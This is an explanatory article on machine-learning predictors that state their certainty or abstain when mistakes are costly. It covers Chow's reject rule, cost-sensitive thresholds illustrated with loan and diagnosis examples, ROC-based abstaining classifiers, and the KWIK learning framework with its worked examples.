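# Explicit certainty predictions when mistakes are costly: abstention, utility-based data mining and robust control

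## What it means for a predictor to state its certainty

In machine learning, a predictor is a program that takes a description of a case and returns an answer about it, such as whether a borrower will repay or what disease a scan shows. Most predictors answer every case. Some also state how certain the answer is, and some can return "I don't know" instead, which researchers call abstention and theory papers write as ⊥. Abstention matters most where a wrong answer costs a lot of money or does irreversible damage, because whoever acts on the predictions can send the doubtful cases elsewhere, although somebody then has to deal with them.

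### A loan desk with a clerk

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) developed a scoring algorithm for mortgages that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures. According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* page, the algorithm has two outputs. "Accept" means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual review, except where its handbook requires one. "Refer", the output for weak applications, means that a human underwriter must assess the loan. The algorithm has no "deny" output, and HUD forbids lenders to accept or refuse a loan on its assessment alone.

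In an invented example, a bank receives 1,000 loan applications. For each one, a classifier (a predictor whose answers are categories) returns "will repay" or "will default", along with its confidence p, the probability it assigns to its own answer being correct. The bank sets a confidence threshold τ of 0.9. If p is at least 0.9, the bank acts on the answer. Otherwise, the classifier abstains and a clerk reads the file.

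Suppose 800 of 1,000 applications clear the threshold, and 24 of those 800 answers are wrong. Coverage, the share of cases the predictor answers, is then 80 percent, and selective risk, the error rate among answered cases, is 3 percent. A real bank would have trouble counting the 24 errors, since it never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Neither figure means much without the other. For example, a classifier could reduce its selective risk to zero by answering one very easy application and passing the other 999 to the clerk.

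Whether the clerk is worth using depends on two costs. The error cost, c_err, is the cost of one wrong answer, and the abstention cost, c_abs, is the cost of one abstention in the same units. The abstention cost must include the clerk's time, the applicant's wait and the clerk's own mistakes. Suppose an error costs $5,000 and a referral $100. The bank then loses $120,000 on the 24 errors and $20,000 on the 200 referrals, or $140,000 in all. If the classifier had answered every case and got 60 of the 200 doubtful ones wrong, it would have made 84 errors and the bank would have lost $420,000.

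If a referral costs $2,000 instead, the same desk costs $520,000, and the bank would do better to let the classifier guess. The break-even price is $1,500 per referral. The classifier's accuracy is the same in both calculations, so the bank can't decide from accuracy alone whether to hire the clerk.

### A bare answer, a probability, or "I don't know"

A predictor can give a bare answer ("will repay"), give an answer with a probability, or choose between a bare answer and "I don't know".

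A bank deciding whether to lend needs to know how likely the applicant is to repay. The UCI Machine Learning Repository distributes the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 past credits, with a cost of 5 for classing a bad customer as good and 1 for classing a good customer as bad. Suppose one applicant has a 95 percent chance of being a good customer and another has a 70 percent chance. A classifier that reports only the likelier category returns "good" for both. For the first applicant, lending has an expected cost of 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 and refusing has one of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the bank should lend. For the second, lending has an expected cost of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and refusing has one of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the bank should refuse even though the applicant will probably repay. The bank can't work this out from the label "good" alone. If a clerk's review costs 0.5, referring the second applicant for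 review is cheaper than either lending or refusing.

An engineer could instead build the 5-to-1 costs into the training, so that the classifier returns "bad" for the 70 percent applicant. That works as long as the costs and the available options stay the same. If the clerk becomes available or the loan is ten times larger, the engineer has to retrain the classifier, whereas a bank that has the probability only has to redo the arithmetic.

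Some early evidence suggests that the quality of these probabilities affects profit. *UBDM 2006* (Zadrozny, Weiss and Saar-Tsechansky, 2006), a report on a workshop about the economics of data mining, describes a loan-pricing method by Nitesh Chawla and Xiangning Li that uses a credit-scoring model's probabilities to set each customer's terms. In preliminary experiments on public data sets, Chawla and Li found a strong relationship between the quality of the probability estimates and profit.

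An output of "I don't know" carries less information than a probability p, because anyone who has p can apply a threshold to decide when to abstain but can't recover p from an abstention. Whoever built the predictor has already decided how much doubt is too much, and that decision implies a judgment, stated or not, about how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. In return, users can act on the output without doing any arithmetic, and theorists can attach a guarantee to it, for instance that every answer the predictor does give is accurate.

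A predictor's stated certainty has to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the predictor is right. Of all the answers given with a confidence of 0.9, about nine in ten should be correct. A classifier can be accurate but badly calibrated, for example if it gets 95 percent of cases right while stating a confidence of 0.7 for each.

A classifier that is calibrated on one population can also be miscalibrated on another. The German Credit data contains 700 good and 300 bad credits from 1973 to 1975, and bad credits are heavily oversampled, according to its R documentation page, *german*. Suppose that only one in twenty of a bank's ordinary credits goes bad, and that the sample is otherwise representative. If a classifier calibrated on the sample gave an applicant a 50 percent chance of default, the true chance would be about 11 percent, and a bank relying on such estimates would refuse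 or refer many applicants unnecessarily.

Certainty is also ambiguous because it can refer to a single answer or to an estimated probability. Someone who has tossed a bent coin ten thousand times can be nearly sure that it lands heads 70 percent of the time and still have a 30 percent chance of being wrong about the next toss. More tosses will make the estimate more precise, but they won't make the next toss easier to predict. In the loan case, a bank may know very precisely how often applicants of some type repay and still be unsure whether a particular applicant will. The confidence p refers to the single answer. Much of the theory of abstention concerns the estimate, and there "I don't know" means that the learner has not yet seen enough data to estimate the probability precisely.

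### What Li, Littman and Walsh claimed in 2008

One of the main sources of that theory is *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), which introduced KWIK learning. A KWIK learner must be accurate whenever it answers and may abstain only a bounded number of times. It chooses from a hypothesis class H, the set of candidate functions from inputs to outputs. For loans, H might contain every rule of the form "will repay if income is at least k times the monthly payment", one for each value of k. Li and colleagues assume that the true function belongs to H. If it doesn't, a learner can eliminate candidates correctly and still become certain of something false.

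The motivating example is a navigation problem. An agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal along one of three paths and tries to find the path with the lowest cost. Each stretch of road is labeled with three known numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The weights are [1, 2, 0], but the agent isn't given them and observes only the cost of each stretch it crosses. On the first trip it takes the middle path, which has four stretches labeled [1, 1, 1], each with a cost of 3, and one labeled [1, 0, 0], with a cost of 1, for a total of 13.

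An ordinary fitting procedure now looks for weights that match the data, and [1, 1, 1] matches perfectly. With those weights, both other paths have an estimated cost of 14, so the agent stays on the middle path forever. But the top path's true cost is 12. Because the agent acts on its wrong guess, it never collects the observation that would correct it.

A learner that keeps track of its certainty instead determines which costs follow from the data whatever the weights are. The bottom path contains a stretch labeled [0, 1, 1], which is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2 and the bottom path must cost 14. The top path contains stretches labeled [0, 0, 1], which no combination of the labels seen so far produces, so the learner can identify their cost as unknown. The agent provisionally assumes that this cost is zero, tries the top path, finds that the assumption is correct,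 and takes the best route from then on.

Li and colleagues end this part of the paper with other possible uses for such learners, including active learning (where a learner chooses which examples to have labeled) and anomaly detection. Finally, they write that when mistakes are costly, "having explicit predictions of certainty can be very useful for decision making." They give two examples, utility-based data mining and learning robust control, and cite one paper for each.

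The paper makes the modest claim that stated certainty can help a decision maker when errors have serious consequences. It supports this with no theorem or experiment, and it doesn't return to either citation. It doesn't claim that abstaining does less harm than guessing, and its framework couldn't show this because it doesn't measure the harm from an error or an abstention. The framework treats a single inaccurate answer as a failure of the whole run, however small the damage. The paper also doesn't claim that the two papers it cites use abstention, and neither of them contains a predictor that returns "I don't know".

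The data-mining citation is to *Maximizing Classifier Utility when Training Data is Costly* (Weiss and Tian, 2006). Utility-based data mining tries to count all the costs and benefits of a predictor, from acquiring the data to the consequences of its errors. Weiss and Tian study how much training data to buy when each example and each error has a cost. Their decision trees classify every case, so the paper fits the 2008 remark only as an example of a setting where errors are costly.

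The two groups may be linked through Littman, who gave an invited talk at the workshop where Weiss and Tian presented their paper. He compared reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting, with utility-based data mining. Zadrozny and colleagues report that he closed by suggesting that keeping costs within bounds might be more practical than minimizing them all jointly. KWIK learning follows the same idea by capping abstentions.

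Any scheme that relies on error costs also has a practical weakness, because the real costs are often unknown. Panelists at the workshop complained of a striking lack of public data with real costs, and noted that researchers often made the costs up at random. Weiss and Tian did not know the true costs for any of their ten data sets, so they tried a wide range of values. For one of the ten, the German Credit data, they assigned the same cost to every error instead of using the costs of 5 and 1 that come with it. This is an argument for reporting probabilities where possible, since a predictor can state p before anyone has settled the cost of an error.

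The robust-control citation uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of control with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step the controller sees the current state and picks an action, and the transition probabilities for that state and action give the chance of each possible next state. With n states and m actions there are n²m transition probabilities, which a learner usually has to estimate from experience.

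Errors in those estimates can do harm. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, by Nilim and El Ghaoui, notes that the best policy is very sensitive to the transition probabilities and that estimates of them are often far from accurate. *Learning Decisions* (Bagnell, 2004) adds that roboticists often want to run learned controllers where failure has relatively serious consequences. The work that Li and colleagues cite is *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* (Bagnell, Ng and Schneider, 2001). Its abstract describes a search for the policy that does best under the worst model in an uncertainty set, the set of transition probabilities still considered plausible given the data. The abstract doesn't mention abstention, but the approach, like KWIK learning, keeps an explicit record of what the data leave uncertain.

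The agent in the navigation example and a robust controller use that record in opposite ways. The agent assumes that an unknown road is free and goes to look, while the controller assumes the worst that the data allow. Optimism suits an agent that can recover from a bad trip and will make many more, but if a bad trip may be its last, the agent is better off being pessimistic. Knowing what is unknown helps in both cases, but it doesn't determine whether to be optimistic or pessimistic.

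### Five answers to costly mistakes

A predictor can say "I don't know" whenever a guess would do more harm on average than abstaining. It can answer only when certain, as a KWIK learner does, however often that means abstaining. It can also accept a few errors in order to abstain less. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) analyzes this trade-off. The predictor's owner can buy more training data so that it makes fewer errors while still answering every case. A controller that has to act at every step can plan for the worst plausible model.

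The choice among them depends first on whether stated certainty can be trusted on new data. Abstaining below a confidence threshold goes wrong when p is badly calibrated, KWIK learning when the truth lies outside H, and robust control when it lies outside the uncertainty set. Buying data doesn't require a statement of certainty for individual cases. The choice also depends on whether the system acts on the certainty it states, since a predictor can report a confidence of 0.6, well under its threshold, and answer anyway. Finally, it depends on what happens after an abstention. The bank's file can wait for a clerk, but a robot halfway down a staircase still has to act immediately.

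## Abstaining when a guess costs more than an abstention

The bank in the loan example set its confidence threshold at 0.9 without working out whether that was the right number. It could have calculated the threshold from its two costs by treating "I don't know" as another action with a cost and choosing, for each loan, the action with the lowest average cost.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs c_err and an abstention costs c_abs. An answer with confidence p has a probability of 1 − p of being wrong, so answering costs (1 − p) · c_err on average. Abstaining costs c_abs whatever the truth turns out to be. Answering is no more expensive than abstaining when (1 − p) · c_err ≤ c_abs, which rearranges to

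p ≥ 1 − c_abs / c_err.

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold τ. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so if an owner considers an error as bad as ten abstentions, the threshold is 0.9.

An error cost the bank $5,000 and a referral $100, which gives a confidence threshold of 0.98. The bank let the classifier answer too readily, and a threshold of 0.9 would have been right only if a referral cost $500. If a referral costs $2,000, the threshold falls to 0.6. Guessing on all 200 doubtful files was cheaper than referring them all at that price, but the bank does better still by referring only the files with confidence below 0.6, if there are any.

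Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, derived the rule for machines that read numerals printed on checks in magnetic ink. Worn printing and electrical noise made some numerals ambiguous, so Chow gave the machine a "reject" output. Each possible mistake could have its own weight, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The machine computes the expected loss from each possible reading and from rejection, then chooses the option with the smallest expected loss. When all errors are equally harmful, this reduces to the single threshold above.

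The cost of abstaining includes the cost of mistakes by whoever takes over the case, so c_abs depends on c_err. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes both the cost of a review and the expert's error rate in its break-even thresholds for handing a case over. If a review costs r and the reviewer gets a fraction e of cases wrong, then c_abs = r + e · c_err, and the threshold becomes 1 − r/c_err − e. Suppose the bank's $100 covers only the clerk's time and the clerk gets 5 percent of files wrong. A referral then costs $350, and the threshold drops from 0.98 to 0.93. This assumes that the clerk is equally reliable on every file, which is optimistic, since files that confuse the classifier may well confuse the clerk.

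An examiner can build the same trade-off between errors and abstentions into a scoring rule. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level that the examiner picks. An answer given with confidence p has an expected score of p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 point, and an error loses that point plus the penalty, or 1/(1 − t) in total. The ratio of the first loss to the second is 1 − t, so Chow's threshold is t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for 0.75, 9 for 0.9 and 99 for 0.99. With no penalty, t is 0, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, for a student or a language model.

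### When one kind of error costs more than another

Errors often differ in cost. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give the example of cancer diagnosis, where a false alarm is unpleasant but the delay caused by a missed cancer can be fatal. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle that the best action is the one with the lowest average cost over the possible truths, weighted by their probabilities.

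The bank that refused an applicant with a 70 percent chance of repaying acted against the more likely outcome. In Elkan's credit-card example, the right decision also depends on the size of the purchase. Approving an honest purchase earns the bank 2 percent of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Refusing an honest purchase costs $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. If a $1,000 purchase has a 5 percent chance of being fraudulent, approving it loses $31 on average and refusing it loses $18, so the bank should refuse it even though it is 95 percent likely to be honest. If a purchase with the same chance of fraud is for $100, approving it loses $3.10 on average and refusing it still loses $18, so the bank should approve it.

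Abstention gives a predictor a third action besides answering "positive" or "negative". Let q be the probability that a case is positive, for example that a patient has a disease. Suppose a missed positive costs 100, a false alarm 10 and an abstention 1. Answering "negative" then costs 100q on average, and answering "positive" costs 10(1 − q). "Negative" has a lower average cost than abstaining only when q is below 0.01, and "positive" only when q is above 0.9. Between those thresholds, the predictor should abstain.

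A single threshold on confidence can't reproduce this. For a patient with q = 0.05, the predictor's confidence in "negative" is 95 percent, but that answer has an expected cost of 5, so the predictor should abstain. For a patient with q = 0.92, its confidence in "positive" is only 92 percent, but the expected cost is 0.8, so it should answer.

As c_abs rises, the two thresholds move toward each other. They meet when c_abs equals the product of the two error costs divided by their sum, which here is 1,000/110, or about 9.1. Above that value, one of the two answers always has a lower expected cost than abstaining, so only a single cutoff remains, at q = 1/11. This is the threshold that Ling and Sheng give for classifiers that must always answer. If both errors cost c_err, the limit is c_err/2, because confidence in the more likely of two classes never falls below 0.5. With ten classes, confidence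 can fall to 0.1, so abstaining can make sense for any c_abs up to 0.9 · c_err.

The cost of abstaining may also depend on the true class. A week's wait for a specialist harms a sick patient more than a healthy one. Suppose abstaining costs 5 for a positive case and still costs 1 for a negative one. The upper threshold then falls from 0.9 to about 0.64, because waiting is a poor choice for someone who is probably sick, while the lower threshold barely moves. In *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, Hu (2011) derives the formulas for this general case and points out that different sets of costs can lead to identical decisions. Costs of 101 for a miss, 19 for a false alarm, and 2 or 1 for abstaining on a positive or a negative case, for example, also give thresholds of 0.01 and 0.9. An auditor therefore can't tell from those thresholds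 whether the designers set the cost of a false alarm at 10 or at 19.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines, using the German Credit costs of 5 and 1 as an example. Refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, but the published table lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. A consistent cash table would have 0 for every refusal, 5 for lending to a bad customer and −1 (a profit) for lending to a good one. If the bank can only lend or refuse, the two tables lead to the same decisions because both put the cutoff at a 5/6 chance of repayment.

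Once the bank can send applications to a clerk, the baseline for measuring costs matters. On the published table, reviewing the applicant with a 70 percent chance of repaying costs 0.5 and refusing costs 0.7. If the bank switched to the cash table, where refusing costs 0, but left the review cost at 0.5, it would wrongly refuse. If the clerk is always right, the review also earns a profit of 1 in 70 percent of cases, so its cost on the cash table is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, which is 0.2 less than refusing, as before.

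### What each extra abstention buys

When all errors cost the same, raising the threshold τ slightly withdraws the answers whose confidence was just above it. A fraction 1 − τ of those answers would have been wrong, so the error rate over all cases falls by 1 − τ for each unit of coverage given up. Preventing one error requires withdrawing two answers around a threshold of 0.5, ten around 0.9 (nine of them correct), and a hundred around 0.99. Raising the threshold is worthwhile as long as (1 − τ) · c_err is greater than c_abs, which is Chow's rule again.

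Chow derived this slope in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), and Agrawala reprinted both of Chow's papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). No other rule has fewer errors at the same coverage, because it would have to swap answers with confidence above τ for answers with confidence below τ, and each swap adds expected errors.

An engineer can also use the slope to estimate the error rate without knowing any of the right answers. The engineer records the share of cases the machine rejects at each threshold, then adds up the errors that the slope implies. Chow saw this as a practical advantage, because a machine can count its own rejections, whereas finding its errors usually takes a human inspector. The estimate is only as good as the probabilities behind it, so an engineer who doubts them still needs an inspector.

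Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved a limit on how often the rule abstains. Whenever the predictor abstains, its answer would have had at least a 1 − τ chance of being wrong. The share of abstentions therefore can't exceed the error rate of a predictor that always answers, divided by 1 − τ. If a classifier would get 1 percent of all cases wrong, a threshold of 0.9 makes it abstain on at most 10 percent of them. At a threshold of 0.99, the limit rises to 100 percent and is uninformative.

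### A worked example

Suppose a predictor chooses between two classes and its confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Its coverage is then 2(1 − τ). Its answers have an average confidence midway between τ and 1, so selective risk is (1 − τ)/2. The error rate over all cases is the product of the two, (1 − τ)². With c_err = 10 and c_abs = 1, the average cost per case is 10(1 − τ)² for the errors plus 1 − 2(1 − τ) for the abstentions.

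| Threshold τ | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors over all cases | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (always answer) | 100% | 25% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 20% | 16% | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 15% | 9% | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 10% | 4% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.925 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.981 |
| 1 (always abstain) | 0% | – | 0% | 1.0 |

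A threshold of 0.9 gives the lowest average cost, as Chow's rule predicts. At that threshold the predictor answers only one case in five, and its average cost is 0.9 per case, compared with 1 for always abstaining and 2.5 for always answering. A threshold of 0.8 is no better than always abstaining, although nine in ten of its answers are correct. Answers with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 cost 1.5 each on average, compared with 1 for an abstention, and that loss cancels the gain from answers with confidence above 0.9.

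Selective abstention helps most when always answering and always abstaining would produce about the same average loss. If the penalty for an abstention rose to 2.5, the average loss would be 2.5 per case under either policy. Using the best threshold, 0.75, would reduce that to about 1.9, a quarter less. At a penalty of 5, the best threshold is 0.5, and the predictor should never abstain.

### When nobody knows the prices

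Hu notes that the costs of errors may be known from the application, but that the costs of rejections are generally unknown. The owner can then set a limit on risk or coverage instead of a cost for rejections. With a maximum selective risk, the system answers as many cases as that limit allows. In the worked example, a maximum of 2 percent requires a threshold of 0.96 and leaves a coverage of only 8 percent. With a minimum coverage, the system makes as few errors as possible while answering the required share of cases. A minimum of 60 percent requires a threshold of 0.7, with a selective risk of 15 percent. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) similarly divides current methods for ambiguous cases into those that need a cost for errors and rejections and those that need a target for coverage or risk.

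A limit still implies a judgment about how bad an error is compared with an abstention. A threshold of 0.96 is best only if an error is as bad as 25 abstentions, and 0.7 only if it is as bad as about three. An owner who disagrees with the implied ratio should change the limit.

Selective risk can also mislead because it is an average over the answered cases. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 gives a selective risk of 5 percent, but the least certain answered cases have a 10 percent chance of error. If the cases are patients, some of them face twice the reported risk.

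Sometimes no threshold meets the risk limit exactly. In one of Chow's examples, five eighths of all cases are clear, and each of the others has a one-in-three chance of error. A predictor with a threshold can answer everything, with 12.5 percent errors, or only the clear cases, with no errors. To answer as many cases as possible at a selective risk of 10 percent, it would have to answer a random five sevenths of the doubtful cases, for a coverage of about 89 percent. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the best strategy under a risk limit when the underlying probabilities are known. If there is instead a fixed penalty for each abstention and each error, the predictor doesn't need to randomize, because answering is better than abstaining for all the doubtful cases, worse for all of them, or equally good for all of them.

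*Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) handles both abstention penalties and limits for two-class problems. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of positives a classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, at every possible cutoff on its score. Pietraszek chooses two points on the curve, one for a strict cutoff and one for a lenient cutoff. The combined classifier returns "positive" for cases that pass both, "negative" for cases that fail both, and abstains on the rest. The method uses only the classifier's ranking of cases, so the scores don't have to be calibrated.

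In the cost-based formulation, the owner specifies all the costs, which together with the ratio of positives to negatives determine the slope of the curve at each of the best cutoffs. With costs of 100, 10 and 1 and equal numbers of positives and negatives, the slope is 9 at the strict cutoff and 1/99 at the lenient one. These are the odds for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, so the two thresholds are the same as before.

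The bounded-abstention formulation caps the share of cases on which the classifier may abstain and minimizes the error cost per answered case. It suits an office where a fixed staff of experts handles the abstentions. If 1,000 cases arrive each day and the experts can handle 150, the cap is 15 percent. The bounded-improvement formulation caps the error cost per answered case and minimizes abstentions, which might suit a medical test that has to reach a required standard. Neither formulation has a general formula for the cutoffs, so Pietraszek searched for them numerically. *On the Use of ROC Analysis for the Optimization of Abstaining Classifiers* (Pietraszek, 2007) later gave an efficient algorithm for both.

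Pietraszek tested each formulation in 180 runs, using a simple probabilistic classifier (naive Bayes) on 15 public data sets with various costs and limits. The abstaining classifier had a significantly lower cost than the best classifier without abstention in 152 of the 180 cost-based runs. With a cap on abstentions, it did better in 179 of 180, but this is weaker evidence for abstaining because the comparison counts only the error cost per answered case and assigns no cost to abstentions.

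The limits had mixed success on test data. On average, the share of abstentions differed from its target by 8 percent of the target, and the reduction in error cost differed from its target by 31 percent. The average reduction was larger than required, but it varied so much between runs (standard deviation 118 percent) that an owner couldn't rely on getting the reduction they had asked for.

For eight of the data sets, including German Credit, the error cost per answered case fell almost in a straight line as abstentions increased. The worked example follows the same pattern, since its selective risk is always a quarter of its coverage. Abstention still has diminishing returns when the line is straight, because each further abstention prevents fewer errors in total than the one before. Whether another abstention is worth its cost depends on how many errors it prevents.

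### Correct probabilities and known prices

If the probabilities are correct and the costs are known, no rule has a lower average cost than Chow's rule. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost in every case, so changing any of its decisions can't lower the average. This holds for any type of predictor, any number of classes and any class frequencies. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) still presents Chow's rule as the optimal decision under a fixed cost of rejection, nearly seventy years after the first paper.

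Both conditions are hard to meet. Real predictors only estimate their probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), prompted language models using the break-even threshold abstained on every ticket in seven tests.

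The assumed costs can also be wrong. If the owner in the worked example believes that an error costs 5 when it really costs 10, the rule gives a threshold of 0.8 and the true cost rises from 0.9 to 1.0, which is no better than abstaining on everything. If the owner believes that an error costs 20, the threshold is 0.95 and the true cost is 0.925, which keeps three quarters of the saving over abstaining on everything. In this example, at least, it is safer to overestimate the cost of an error than to underestimate it by the same factor.

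Giving every abstention the same penalty is also a simplification. The first file referred in the morning may go to a clerk with nothing else to do, while the hundredth delays every file behind it. A cap on abstentions is a crude way to account for this, because it puts no penalty on referrals until the cap is reached and then allows no more.

Some owners won't set a value for c_err, for instance when an error could kill someone. As c_err grows, the threshold approaches 1, and in the limit the predictor may answer only when it is certain. In the worked example, its coverage then falls to zero.

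## Answering only when certain: the KWIK guarantee

KWIK learning suits an owner who considers one error worse than any number of abstentions. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes it as the case where errors have infinite cost and abstentions have finite cost, at least if the learner sees the right answer in every round.

A KWIK learner can still answer when mistakes are that serious, because it reaches certainty by elimination rather than by estimating a probability. It assumes that the true function belongs to H and discards every candidate that conflicts with the data. Once all the remaining candidates give the same answer for a case, that answer must be right, even if more than one candidate remains.

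### The protocol

Li and colleagues define KWIK learning as an exchange between a learner and an environment, which is whatever supplies the cases. Both know the hypothesis class H and two numbers, ε and δ. The environment chooses a target function from H and keeps it secret. Each round then has the same steps:

1. The environment picks an input x.
2. The learner returns either an answer or ⊥.
3. An answer must be within ε of the true value y. A single answer outside that margin makes the whole run a failure.
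4. After ⊥, the learner observes the true value, possibly with random noise. If y is a probability, the learner sees only one outcome, such as whether this borrower repaid.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The total number of abstentions must stay below a bound B(ε, δ), ideally polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Both conditions must hold for every target in H and every sequence of inputs, including the worst one an adversary could pick.

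The learner gets no feedback on its answers, so a wrong answer goes undetected within the protocol. An abstention is also a request for data, which makes it more useful than an abstention under Chow's rule, where the case goes to the clerk and the predictor learns nothing from it.

### How KWIK differs from earlier guarantees

Learning theory already had two standard guarantees. A probably approximately correct (PAC) learner first trains on labeled examples drawn at random from a fixed distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases from the same distribution must then be at most ε. A mistake-bound learner must answer every input from the start and is told whenever it is wrong. An opponent may choose the inputs. The learner's total number of mistakes must stay below a limit, but they can come at any time.

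*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) explains that any KWIK learner for a classification problem can be converted into a mistake-bound learner. The new learner guesses wherever the original would have abstained, so it makes at most as many mistakes as the original would have made abstentions. The conversion doesn't work in the other direction, because a mistake-bound learner doesn't have to identify which of its answers are guesses.

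Twenty years before KWIK, Rivest and Sloan (1988) added abstention to the PAC setting in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. Their learner takes random examples and produces a program that outputs "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". The program is reliable if its "Yes" and "No" answers are never wrong. A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this condition, so the learner must also be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ its program abstains on at most a fraction ε of cases.

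Rivest and Sloan illustrate this with the US tax rules on who counts as a dependent. A teacher breaks the rule into small parts and teaches one part per lesson. For each part, the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples so far and relies on the part only when all the remaining formulas agree. The finished program might output "I don't know" for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died. Such a case is so rare that abstaining hardly matters, and abstaining is better than misclassifying her.

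| Framework | Where inputs come from | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | A fixed distribution | A small share of cases | Not available |
| Mistake-bound | An opponent | A limited number | Not available |
| Rivest and Sloan | A fixed distribution | None | A small share of cases |
| KWIK | An opponent | None, with probability at least 1 − δ | A limited number |

If the population changes after training, a reliable program still makes no errors, because reliability covers every possible input, but it may abstain far more often. A KWIK learner keeps learning from the cases where it abstains, so the total number of abstentions stays under the bound for any sequence of inputs. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) also uses the name "reliable learning" for KWIK.

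### Learning from one's own choices

The navigation example from the 2008 paper shows why the source of the inputs matters. The agent's first trip along the middle path shows that the unknown weights satisfy w₁ = 1 and w₂ + w₃ = 2, but not how the 2 splits between w₂ and w₃. The fitted weights [1, 1, 1] and the true weights [1, 2, 0] therefore both remain possible.

The agent can therefore work out the cost of any road whose second and third labels are equal, because that cost depends on w₂ and w₃ only through their sum. The bottom path consists entirely of such roads: four labeled [1, 1, 1], one labeled [0, 1, 1] and one labeled [0, 0, 0], for a total of 4 × 3 + 2 + 0 = 14. Li and colleagues give its cost as 15 when they introduce the graph and later as 14, which is correct.

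The top path has four roads labeled [1, 1, 1] and two labeled [0, 0, 1], so it costs 12 + 2w₃. The agent provisionally assumes that w₃ is zero, which is correct and saves it 1 on every later trip. If w₃ had been 1, the trip would have cost 14, and the agent would have lost 1 once before going back to the middle path.

This works for labels of any length d. The learner answers if the new label is a linear combination of labels it has already seen, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention adds a label that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, which can happen at most d times. The agent therefore takes a worse path than necessary on at most d trips, or three in this example.

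On every trip, the agent with the fitted weights takes a path that costs 1 more than the best one, yet it meets both older standards. It predicts that the middle path will cost 13, and it is right every time. Its error rate on the roads it travels is therefore zero, as a PAC guarantee would require. It also satisfies any mistake bound, because it never makes another observable mistake.

The best argument for KWIK is that its guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, even when the learner's own actions determine what comes next. A PAC guarantee covers only new cases that resemble the training cases, and an agent that changes its route also changes which cases it sees. Li and colleagues developed the framework to explain why certain reinforcement-learning algorithms work, among them R-max, which explores by treating unknown states optimistically.

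### Eliminating candidates

Enumeration is the simplest general KWIK algorithm for a finite H and observations without noise. Suppose a bank knows that an applicant repays if and only if their income is at least k times the monthly payment, where k is an unknown whole number from 1 to 10. If an applicant's income is 4.5 times the payment, the candidates with k from 1 to 4 predict repayment and the other six predict default, so the learner abstains. The bank makes the loan to find out, and the applicant repays, which rules out the six. If the next applicant's ratio is 6, all four remaining candidates predict repayment, so the learner can predict it without knowing k.

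Whenever the learner abstains, at least two candidates disagree, so the right answer eliminates at least one of them. The true candidate is never eliminated, so the learner can abstain at most |H| − 1 times, which is nine here. An opponent can force all nine abstentions by sending applicants with ratios of 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 9.5, all of whom default, because each applicant then eliminates only one candidate.

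The bound can be far smaller than the number of possible inputs. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, one of a bar's regular customers starts a fight whenever present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict from who is there whether a fight will start. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorized the outcome for each group might have to abstain once on each. But there are only 90 ways to pick a troublemaker and a peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most 89 abstentions.

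H can also be infinite. Suppose the learner has to predict the distance from any location on a map to a hidden point. The first observed distance puts the hidden point on a circle. A second observation from a different location usually leaves two possibilities, mirror images across the line through the two locations. Any location on that line is equally far from both possibilities, so the learner can answer there. A third observation from off the line identifies the hidden point, so the learner never abstains more than three times.

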